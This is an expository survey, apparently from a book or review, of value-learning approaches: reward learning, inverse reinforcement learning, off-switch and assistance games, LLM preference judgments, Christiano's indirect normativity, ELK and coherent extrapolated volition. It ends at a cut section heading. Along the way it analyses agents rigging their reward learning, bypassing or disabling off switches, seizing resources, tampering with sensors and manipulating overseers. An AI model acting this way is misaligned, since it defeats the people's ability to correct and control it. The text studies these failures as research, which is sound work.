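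In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) restate the problem in terms of the learning process. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probability. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask.

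They tested this with a simulated agent on a small grid. The agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary learner with an uninfluenceable one.

- When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them and went for the money. It valued this at 4.9, since it was still undecided between the two careers, but its score under the correct function was −0.1. The uninfluenceable agent took the stethoscope and scored 0.9.
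- When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and only then collected the money. It scored 9.5, while the other agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it will be rewarded if its own side loses. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one the agent is rewarded for, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

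Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it learns nothing about that reward by forging the note. However, designers must settle much more in advance, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Being able to make such modifications is one of the main reasons for using a learner.

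Armstrong's earlier paper offers an alternative that does not use probabilities over values. The agent pursues u until it receives a signal and then switches to v, with a constant added to v so that the expected total is the same whether or not the switch happens. The agent therefore gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But before the signal arrives, it will sacrifice anything that is valuable under v for the slightest gain in u.

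### Inverse reinforcement learning

Even a learner with no incentive to manipulate anyone needs a rule that connects what people do with what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that people act optimally apart from random errors. A common version assumes that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the action's value under a candidate reward function and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action.

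Maria, the doctor who tends to fund her friends' research, might value loyalty, which would make funding a friend worth 1 more to her than funding a stranger with a better project. Or she might care only about cures, which would make it worth 1 less. With β = 1, she would fund the friend 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each time she funds a friend, the odds that she values loyalty are multiplied by about 2.7. If the hypotheses started out equally likely, after five such choices the learner would assign a probability above 99% to the loyalty hypothesis. But if her favouritism is a bias that she would disown, that hypothesis is wrong, and more data of this kind will only raise the probability the learner assigns to it.

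*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using a person's other values as evidence too, because human values have a rational structure in which some follow from others. If Maria values fairness in every other part of her work, that counts against treating her favouritism as one of her values. This evidence helps only if the learner already has some idea of how a reasonable person's values fit together.

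### Why simplicity cannot separate goals from mistakes

A more ambitious learner could infer a person's goals and biases together, preferring the simplest explanation of their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows why this does not work.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner already knows the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation, and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some planner always turns it into π. For example, Maria's behaviour is compatible with wanting to spread cancer, if her planner is bad enough at achieving that goal.

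We might expect a simplicity prior to rule out such strange explanations. But three degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is always 0, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person is perfectly rational. The reward is 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
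- The person is perfectly irrational. The reward is −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof compares pairs by the length of the shortest program that produces each one. Running a planner on its reward function produces π, so a short addition turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for π. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π. A short program can also turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs, for instance by attaching "the reward is always 0", so the complexity of each degenerate pair is within a small constant of the minimum for compatible pairs.

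The true pair also has an opposite that is almost as simple. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and reversing the two signs takes only a few extra bits. A learner that inferred this pair would take the person's reward function to be −R, and maximising it would work against what the person wants.

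The remaining step is to show that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this but don't prove it. An accurate account of someone's biases has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. Judgments about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so π alone does not determine them. Suppose describing Maria's policy takes a million bits, the degenerate pairs add 100 bits, and the true pair adds 10,000. The prior then makes each degenerate pair 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as likely as the true one. Since all the pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, watching her for longer can't change this ratio.

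As with any result about program length, the constants depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is very short. The theorem covers languages in which a short program can express operations such as reversing a sign. It also assumes that the learner uses only behaviour and simplicity. People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, often with similar results, so they must share further assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and think a learner may need only a few of them. In reply, Vanessa Kosoy proposes inferring goals from the program a person runs, which contains more information than their behaviour.

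### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a person and a machine get the same payoff, but only the person knows the function that determines it. The person also knows that the machine is trying to help and can act to inform it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this set-up in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off.

The robot is considering an action with utility U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot doesn't know U, but it knows that a rational human will allow the action only if U is at least 0. Suppose U is 10 with probability 70% and −10 with probability 30%.

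Act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot waits because the human will stop it exactly when stopping is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that U is 10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. But if the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, so the robot bypasses the switch. In this example, the robot defers only while its own chance of being wrong is greater than the human's.

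Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as U increases, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As σ approaches 0, the first term also approaches 0. If the human makes random errors, the second term stays above zero, so the robot stops deferring. This is sometimes what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

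A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but the robot would then be worse at choosing which actions to propose. The loss grows with the number of available actions. The result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

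Later work has found more ways for deference to fail. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recasts the game so that the human sends the robot a message, and notes again that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure of what an irrational human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that advanced agents will usually treat their goals as settled, which would make deference the exception. It acknowledges Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference may make it a stable trait. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the problem by giving shutdown commands absolute priority, which the robot's confidence about the task can't outweigh.

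Deference can also fail when the human is perfectly rational but doesn't know everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

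| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant bypasses the user for the user's benefit, but a designer who relies on the off switch has still lost some control.

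Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows. They also construct games in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less, although the first result suggests the opposite. In other games, letting the two exchange a limited number of messages also makes the assistant defer less.

### Computing and learning to assist

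Assistance games are hard to solve because each player has to reason about what the other will infer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a class of games in which a robot can identify the human's goal from a single action, and show how ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can fail in them.

In one example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. At one point, the person can place a block on the side, which suits either shape, or on top, which suits only B. A robot that treats the person as working alone expects a side placement every time if the goal is A and half the time if it is B, so seeing a side placement doubles the odds of A. If the robot began with a 30% belief in A, the odds go from 3:7 to 6:7. Its belief rises only to 46%, so it builds B. Whenever the robot starts with more than a two-thirds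 belief in B, a person who wants A can't correct it in one move, however rationally they act.

A robot can do better by treating the placement as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so placing it on the side indicates A. This removes the barrier, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning reaches an optimal solution for their class of games. Critics worry that this approach depends on people choosing their actions as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the approach makes the robot more responsive to people's actions even when its model of those people is wrong, though their experiments cover only the block-building task.

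Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the human's preference can change every round and the assistant sees only the human's action and the resulting reward. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows one of the algorithms, which ordinary users won't do.

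Particular tasks may be much easier than this worst case. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in the building game Minecraft even though each person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

### Language models as judges of preferences

Developers can also give a language model a description of what someone wants, ask it to put numbers on that person's preferences, and fit a utility function to the answers. This works only if some utility function fits the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one does, using models' judgments about another person rather than the models' own preferences.

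They asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $250 for a room listed at $200 and $330 for one listed at $240. The first room is then worth $50 more than its price to that person, and the second $90 more, so the model should also answer that the second price would have to rise by $40 to make the person indifferent.

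Ford and colleagues wrote three descriptions of a person's preferences for each domain, which gave nine groups of questions. They asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers to reduce random variation. For each group, they looked for the utility function closest to the averages. They let every item have any value and assumed only that each extra dollar paid reduces utility by one dollar.

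No model was consistent across all nine groups. Five models failed the statistical test in every group, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The table shows the typical error left after fitting the best utility function, as a percentage of the listed prices. The last column shows how often answers about pairs differed from answers about single items by more than chance would explain.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Pair and item answers differ |
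|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% |

Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest error for hotels. This may be because its answers varied more between calls, which makes inconsistency harder to detect. The hotel questions had a different structure from the others, so the larger errors there do not show that hotels are harder to judge.

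The errors for flights and apartments are small enough that a fitted utility function might be useful for many choices. But in 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers, so a system's choice would depend on which kind its designer used. Ford and colleagues also compared direct answers about two offers with the sum of answers along a chain of intermediate offers. The two results differed in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases, though they rarely favoured opposite offers.

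Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so their study can't show which kind of question better reveals what people want, or whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. People's answers also change with the wording of a question. A value learner that uses such judgments as evidence therefore needs to account for how each kind of question distorts the answers. It can't learn this from how consistent the answers are, because a model could be perfectly consistent and still wrong about the person.

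## Defining utility as the verdict of a simulated human

A value learner that watches Maria fund her friends can't tell whether loyalty is one of her values or a lapse from them. Maria might be able to tell, given enough time to think. Christiano's 2012 proposal relies on this kind of reflection, defining utility as the number a simulated human would settle on after thinking for as long as they liked, with all the help they wanted. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a short introduction to the proposal, he argues that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone with more time.

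### The construction

The definition combines H, a mathematical model of one human brain, with T, an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. H specifies how that human would respond to any input. The designers would record a real brain in great detail and define H as the simplest system that fits the data. A programming language such as Python, with no limit on memory, would be precise enough to define T.

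The process then runs as follows:

1. The simulated person starts with full use of the computer.
2. They make themselves a pleasant place to work and find company, such as copies of themselves, simulations of other people, or people from a simulated world like Earth.
3. This community considers what should happen in the real world, for as long as it needs and with whatever tools it builds.
4. It returns a number between 0 and 1, which is the agent's utility.

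If the person accidentally starts a program that never ends, the process returns nothing. The designers could let the person safely try any program that finishes within, for example, a million years. But Christiano also wants the person to be able to run programs of any length, so no time limit gives complete protection. One reader suggested giving T an instruction for checking whether a program will ever stop. No real computer could have such an instruction, but a mathematical definition can include one, though this would make T harder to reason about.

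A utility function normally takes an outcome and returns a number, but this process takes no input. Its result can still depend on what the agent does, because the simulated people can simulate worlds like ours, find the agent there, and base the number on how it behaves. Suppose they would return 0.9 if the simulated agent protects people and 0.1 if it doesn't. The real agent runs the same program as the simulated one, so in the same situation they make the same choice. If the real agent protects people, the simulated one does too, and the process returns 0.9.

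The version in Arbital's entry on indirect decision theory avoids this complication by having the person rate each possible world. Most of the objections below apply to both versions.

### Maximising a number that nobody has computed

The agent only has to estimate the result of the simulation, not run it, and it can start estimating on a weak computer. This answers one early critic, who complained that the plan relied on "nonexistent human-simulations running on nonexistent hardware". *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". Nobody will ever count these primes, but the number is well defined, and mathematicians can estimate it closely.

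Mathematics already fixes what H and T would return, unlike the result of a coin toss, and the agent is uncertain only because it can't finish the calculation. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, since it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. The designers therefore need another way to assign sensible probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Once the agent has those probabilities, it can average over the verdicts the person might reach, just as a value learner averages over candidate utility functions.

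Suppose the agent, which simulates a human named Maria, has to choose between two cancer research plans. Plan A finds a cure sooner but involves painful experiments on thousands of monkeys. Plan B uses cell cultures and takes longer. The agent estimates a 60% chance that Maria would conclude, after long reflection, that the monkeys' suffering matters little, and a 40% chance that she would conclude it matters a great deal.

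| | Suffering matters little (60%) | Suffering matters greatly (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Plan B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 |

The most likely verdict favours plan A, but the agent chooses plan B. If it chose A, it would gain 0.1 when its best guess was right and lose 0.6 when it was wrong. Plan B is better as long as the chance that the suffering matters greatly is above one in seven.

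The agent has a reason to gather more information, like the drone that phones before it flies. It might read moral philosophy or ask the real Maria what she thinks. It would treat her answer as evidence about what she would say after centuries of thought, and might sometimes overrule it.

The value of information could also give the agent a reason to seize resources, if a better estimate requires an enormous amount of computation. In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant warned that the agent might use up the universe in working out what people want. Another replied that an agent clever enough to see the advantage of taking over the world should also see that the simulated people would want it to do so without destroying anything. That is plausible if the agent roughly understands human values before it becomes powerful, but the definition doesn't guarantee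 that it will. The same participant was more worried that an AI with a realistic amount of computing power would be unable to do anything with such a goal.

Christiano wrote that "you wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out", but he thought the proposal was useful because it was precise enough for critics to say exactly where it would go wrong.

### Reasoning about an abstract definition

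We can work out some consequences of the definition without calculating anything. A decent person would almost certainly still oppose torture after a thousand years of thought, so torture almost certainly lowers the agent's utility. Christiano hopes an agent that can reason as well as we do would see this too.

A critic in the same discussion showed why it might not. Suppose the designers replace the brain recording in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the recording but practically impossible to reverse. The definition now begins with a search through all possible recordings for the one with this code. It still picks out the same person, and we still know that torture lowers the utility, because we know whose brain it was. But an agent that has only the formal definition can't learn anything about the person unless it breaks the code.

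The reply was that the agent could notice how well people predict one another, then copy their methods or ask them. The critic doubted that the agent could do this before it had a usable model of a human, and also wondered what it would ask, since nobody can define "torture" formally.

Language models have made this last point less worrying, since they can discuss torture and people's reasons for opposing it without a formal definition. But an agent that is an excellent judge of human opinion could still fail to realise that its goal has anything to do with human opinion. It has to infer, from a mathematical description of the simplest system that fits some data, that the H in its utility function is a person.

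### Influence in the wrong direction

A fixed calculation seems uninfluenceable, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because nothing the agent does to the real Maria changes what H and T would return. The exception is when the simulated people study the agent.

The agent would succeed most easily if the process returned 1 whatever the agent did. It can't send the simulated people a message asking for this. But if they examine its program before deciding how to calculate the number, they will learn how it is disposed to act and respond to that. The agent could then benefit from being disposed to act in whatever way would persuade them to choose such a process. One participant considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

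Others answered that the simulated people should not run the agent until they know how to do so safely, just as they should not run any other dangerous AI. The agent should control the number, but not the people who decide how to calculate it. This advice is sensible, and the people would have unlimited time to follow it. However, they must eventually study the agent, since that is how the number comes to depend on its behaviour, and the designers cannot check that the people will take enough care. Having the person rate possible worlds reduces the danger, because they can rate a world without first working out how the agent would respond to their rating.

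The arrangement also resembles a trade between parties who can never communicate. The agent has power in our world but cares only about a number in the simulated one, while the simulated people control that number and care about our world, so each can give the other what it wants. Commenters on *An argument against indirect normativity* consider whether outside agents could exploit such a link through blackmail, and one accepts that this is a weakness of the approach.

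### Choosing the person and the surroundings

The designers have to decide whose brain to model, at what point in that person's life to start, what surroundings to simulate, and how long to let the process run. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each of these decisions is moral, though it looks technical. For example, hunger makes people think less clearly and act less generously, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but people who have never been hungry may find it harder to care about those who are. Although people have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, nobody has useful intuitions about how long a simulated brain should spend on the question.

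The simulated person's surroundings are hard to get right. One reader imagined being locked in a box for life to answer a moral question, and suspected that he would go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person would have unlimited computing power and could make their surroundings extremely pleasant. The reader then worried that someone who could have anything might start by creating an attractive companion and never get to the question. Even a conscientious person would have to organise a society of simulated people and keep everyone's values from drifting over a very long time, which another reader thought far too hard for one person. Christiano also pointed out that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter.

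A comment under *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* praises the 2012 design for assuming little about what morality is, since the simulated person can work that out too. But it also suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, particularly on what earns them status, and that some people may want to protect their current views from further reflection. Such a person could fail to reconsider their views even with unlimited time.

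Different starting points might still lead to utility functions that match on what matters most. Suppose one function assigns 0.9 to a world of villages and 0.7 to a world of cities, another assigns 0.7 and 0.9, and both assign 0 to extinction. An agent with either function will prevent extinction, and a person who would have preferred the other function loses only 0.2. This is reassuring if the agent chooses among worlds like these. But a powerful agent may aim for a world that nobody has imagined, and two functions that match on extinction may differ completely on that world.

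### Reflection that does not settle

The process returns a useful answer only if the person's views eventually stop changing, or at least stop changing much. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives a precise definition of stable views. Suppose someone has a few days to answer a question Q and can consult a function J, which answers any question they put to it. Call their answer R[Q, J]. Since they can consult J as often as they like, their answers should be at least as good as J's. If they give the same answer as J to every question, so that J = R[J], then J represents their considered judgment, because further reflection doesn't change J's answers.

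At least one such J always exists, provided its answers can be random. This follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, and the case of a single yes-or-no question shows why. Let p be the probability that J answers "yes", and f(p) the probability that the person answers "yes" after consulting J. If f is continuous, its graph must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere from 0 to 1, and a J with that value of p is stable.

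However, a stable judgment need not be a good one. If the person always disagrees with J, then f(p) = 1 − p and the only stable point is p = 1/2, so their considered judgment is a coin toss. If they always trust J, then f(p) = p and every value of p is stable, so the definition gives no reason to prefer "yes" or "no" as what they really think.

*On the limits of idealized values* raises the same kind of problem for the philosophical view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Its concerns include circularity and indeterminacy. It concludes that, without some strong empirical assumptions, idealisation can't supply the authoritative standard that some people hope for.

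Christiano's approach lets the person deliberate for so long that their views have probably settled. The designers do not need a theory of how those views will settle, but they have no way to tell whether the views would settle at all. Kosoy's alternative infers goals from the program that a person runs, and does not depend on where reflection would lead.

### Leaving the hard questions to wiser selves

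If the simulated people are wiser than we are and have unlimited time, they seem able to solve any problem that we can't. This makes the proposal attractive, but it also makes its mistakes hard to find. A defender can answer almost any criticism by saying that the simulated people would notice the flaw and correct it. That is a prediction, and if it is wrong, the agent will still pursue whatever they return.

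We can already describe ways for the process to fail, such as social pressure among the simulated people or a gradual distortion of their personalities. If that happened, we would not accept their verdict as a statement of our values. So the verdict can't be what we mean by our values, even if it is often good evidence about them. A designer who could say exactly what counts as failure could add a check to the definition, but specifying this would require some of the philosophical work that the proposal was supposed to postpone.

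The designers have to settle some questions themselves. In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant argued that the simulated people could do the moral philosophy, but that the designers must understand in advance how the agent will use the result. The agent will optimise whatever the process returns, so the form of the result has to be able to express human values. The participant doubted that a single number was flexible enough. Christiano replied that the simulated people could use the number to control the agent in detail. For example, they could give a high number only if the agent replaced itself with a different kind of agent. If that works, the designers need to get only the first agent right, but they must do so before anyone wiser can help.

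### The moral status of simulated people

Many philosophers believe that having a mind depends on what a system computes, not on what it is made of. If they are right, a sufficiently detailed simulation of Maria would be conscious and could suffer as much as she can. Writing down Christiano's definition does not create anyone, but the agent has to estimate what Maria would conclude, and a very accurate way to do that would be to simulate her. On this view, a million simulations of her, each lasting a hundred years, would create a hundred million years of conscious life, some of it perhaps lonely or miserable.

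"Mind crime" means harm to minds that exist inside a computer. In the reading group discussion *Superintelligence 21*, a participant raised it as an objection to a different proposal of Bostrom's, in which an AI would adopt the values that AIs built by other civilisations would have. The participant expected that the easiest accurate way to model those civilisations would be to simulate their members' minds in full.

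The usual defense of the 2012 design is that rough estimates don't require detailed simulations. We can predict that Maria would oppose torture without creating a second Maria. This works for easy questions, but the earlier monkey example is a hard one, and a better answer might require a more detailed model. An agent that expected Maria to condemn the creation of suffering minds would have a reason to avoid such models, but it would need to reach that conclusion early, using only crude models.

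The simulated people would face the same problem. They could find company, or find the agent, by simulating worlds like Earth, but this would also recreate the suffering in Earth's history. One commenter argued that no moral person would do this, even in a hypothetical world, in which case the people best suited to the task would refuse to use one of the main methods for doing it.

If the agent's goal counted everyone equally, simulated people could outnumber us by so much that the agent would devote nearly all its resources to them. Another commenter disliked this result, but also disliked giving people less weight because they live in a machine.

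### The 2021 version

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) returned to the idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge* while working on another problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these videos, the diamond looks safe only because someone has tampered with the camera. The AI must in some sense know about the tampering to have predicted the video correctly, but the people watching do not. The problem is to train the AI to answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

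They look for a method that works for narrow questions, which people already understand and which have unambiguous answers. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is one, and "How good will the distant future be if you do this?" is not. In an appendix, they explain how truthful answers to narrow questions might still be enough to define a utility function:

1. Maria considers the different versions of herself who might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does today. She asks the AI narrow questions about them, such as whether each has eaten, whether she is safe, and whether she is really Maria or an impostor. She then picks the version she would most trust to decide what happens next.
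2. The AI predicts whom that Maria would pick in turn, from the same range of possible futures.
3. The process repeats many times. The delegates gradually become wiser, and any of them may pick another person or a machine instead of a later version of herself.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

No one in the chain has to judge anything far beyond their own understanding. Today's Maria doesn't know what the world should look like in a thousand years, but she can tell which version of tomorrow's Maria she would rather be, the one who had dinner or the one who didn't.

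Christiano replaced the earlier definition partly because he was not confident that an AI capable of gaining power could also reason about H and T. He also thought the simulated person would live in such strange circumstances that their conclusions might differ from those of real people. The new version relies on predictions about people who live in the real world under an AI's protection, and on the kinds of forecasts that any power-seeking AI would have to make for its own purposes.

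The AI does not need to know much about what the later delegates will value, because whatever it is, they will want to be alive and to have resources. The AI can therefore keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and wait for instructions. Christiano and colleagues assume that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy and does not interfere much with gaining influence. They also assume that people will accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to work out what they want. An AI with this goal would still seek power, and people would rely on its answers to narrow questions to find out whether it was using that power to protect them.

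Small errors could add up over a long chain. If each daily step had a one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake that no later delegate could correct, the chance of avoiding one for three years would be about a third. Christiano and colleagues accept that the process may go wrong, but point out that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. They add that people can be as cautious about those choices with an AI as without one. This is a fair reply if the AI leaves the pace and conditions of people's lives roughly as they were. If it changes them a lot, we can learn less from ordinary life about how large the errors will be.

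Manipulation is harder to deal with because narrow questions may not reveal it. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement to show Maria. Five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips, and nothing has seemed wrong to her at any point. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing her with the other people she might have become. If she could have seen any of a thousand advertisements, and had no preference among them at the time, perhaps 999 of the resulting Marias would think the paperclips a terrible waste. Averaging the judgments of all thousand gives the manipulated Maria very little influence, and nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked.

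Averaging can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people slowly go mad in almost any atmosphere except the one they evolved in. Then most of the possible Marias would be mad, and the average would mostly reflect their verdicts. Christiano and colleagues would use the average only as a starting point, and would override it given evidence that one set of conditions most resembles those in which humans have always lived.

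The AI might also find it easier to make future people content than to serve them well. The remedy is to have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that manipulating the people in a future doesn't improve its score. Christiano has acknowledged that, with this arrangement, people may favour their own future over the alternatives, or refuse to admit that something went wrong in their past, because correcting it would mean they never existed.

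The method also requires the AI to answer questions about what people would have done in futures that it won't bring about. Christiano and colleagues think this may be an open problem even for an AI that answers narrow questions truthfully. They present the definition as a rough illustration of why narrow answers might be enough, not as a goal anyone should give a machine.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

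The proposals so far depend on one person, or on delegates that person chooses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 to consult all of humanity. He started from the difference between what people ask for and what they would want if they understood their situation better. Someone who asks for a sandwich without knowing that the bread is mouldy does not, in this sense, want that sandwich. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes extrapolating a person's decisions by asking what they would choose if they knew more, had more self-control, or had time to consider more arguments, excluding any that work by "hacking" the person's brain.

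Coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates everyone's wishes and has the AI act where the results agree. Suppose that, after extrapolation, nearly everyone wants to cure a disease, but people are evenly divided about whether to build cities on the remaining wilderness. The AI would cure the disease and leave the wilderness alone. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious about acting on apparent agreement and to respond quickly to objections.

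The two proposals leave different things unspecified. Christiano's definition is precise enough to write as a program, but it leaves the simulated person to decide how to reflect, whom to consult and how to combine their views. Yudkowsky specifies the kinds of improvement and includes everyone, but gives no formula for how much a person should learn, in what order they should hear the arguments, or how to measure agreement. That order could affect his result as much as the choice of surroundings affects Christiano's.

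*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* leans towards Yudkowsky's proposal, because choosing any single brain would be extremely controversial and consulting everyone seems more democratic. Christiano's simulated person could also consult everyone, by simulating the rest of humanity and adopting whatever they agreed on, but humanity would then have a say only because that person had decided to give it one.

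Selfish values cause trouble whether the agent consults one simulated person or everyone. If Maria's values are partly selfish, her simulated self might tell the agent to look after the simulation instead of the real Maria. Consulting everyone prevents any one person from taking everything, but it leaves open what to do with selfish wishes. Maria and Tom may each want the best house for themselves, however much they learn. Their wishes would then never cohere, and an AI that acts only on agreement would have no instructions about the house.

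## Pointing a formal definition at one particular human

If H, the brain model in Christiano's definition, models something other than the intended person, the agent will act on the wrong verdict, however carefully the designers wrote the rest. To specify a person such as Maria, they need a rule that picks her out from everything else that mathematics can describe, because her name means nothing in a formula.

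### The shortest program that fits the data

The obvious way to define H is to record what Maria's brain receives and how it responds, then take the shortest program that produces those responses from those inputs. Suppose the responses come to 10 billion bits. A program that just stores them has to be about that long, and it can't answer a question Maria has never heard. If a program that models her brain takes 1 billion bits, it is far shorter than the stored copy, and it can answer new questions.

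Unfortunately, programs much shorter than the brain model may reproduce the same data. Christiano (2011) argued in *Hazards for formal specifications* that in a deterministic universe with a short description, the best specification of a person would essentially be the description of the universe. Suppose the laws and starting conditions take 10,000 bits, and the place and time of the recording another 1,000. This 11,000-bit program reproduces all the data without isolating anything about Maria. It also has no input for a new question. The designers could require one, but there are many ways to insert a question into a simulated universe, and the recording gives little evidence about which of them leaves Maria intact.

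Another rival is a program that contains a powerful agent that simulates Maria. With enough resources, this agent can run the experiment in advance to find out what she will say, so a program that reads the agent's output can fit the data as well as one that reads hers. If the agent also controls her surroundings, it can decide the results without her noticing. Christiano considered, too, a subject who realises that others are trying to specify its behaviour and shapes its responses to influence them. Other measures of complexity might solve some of these problems, but he saw no general solution.

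### Reasoners inside simple programs

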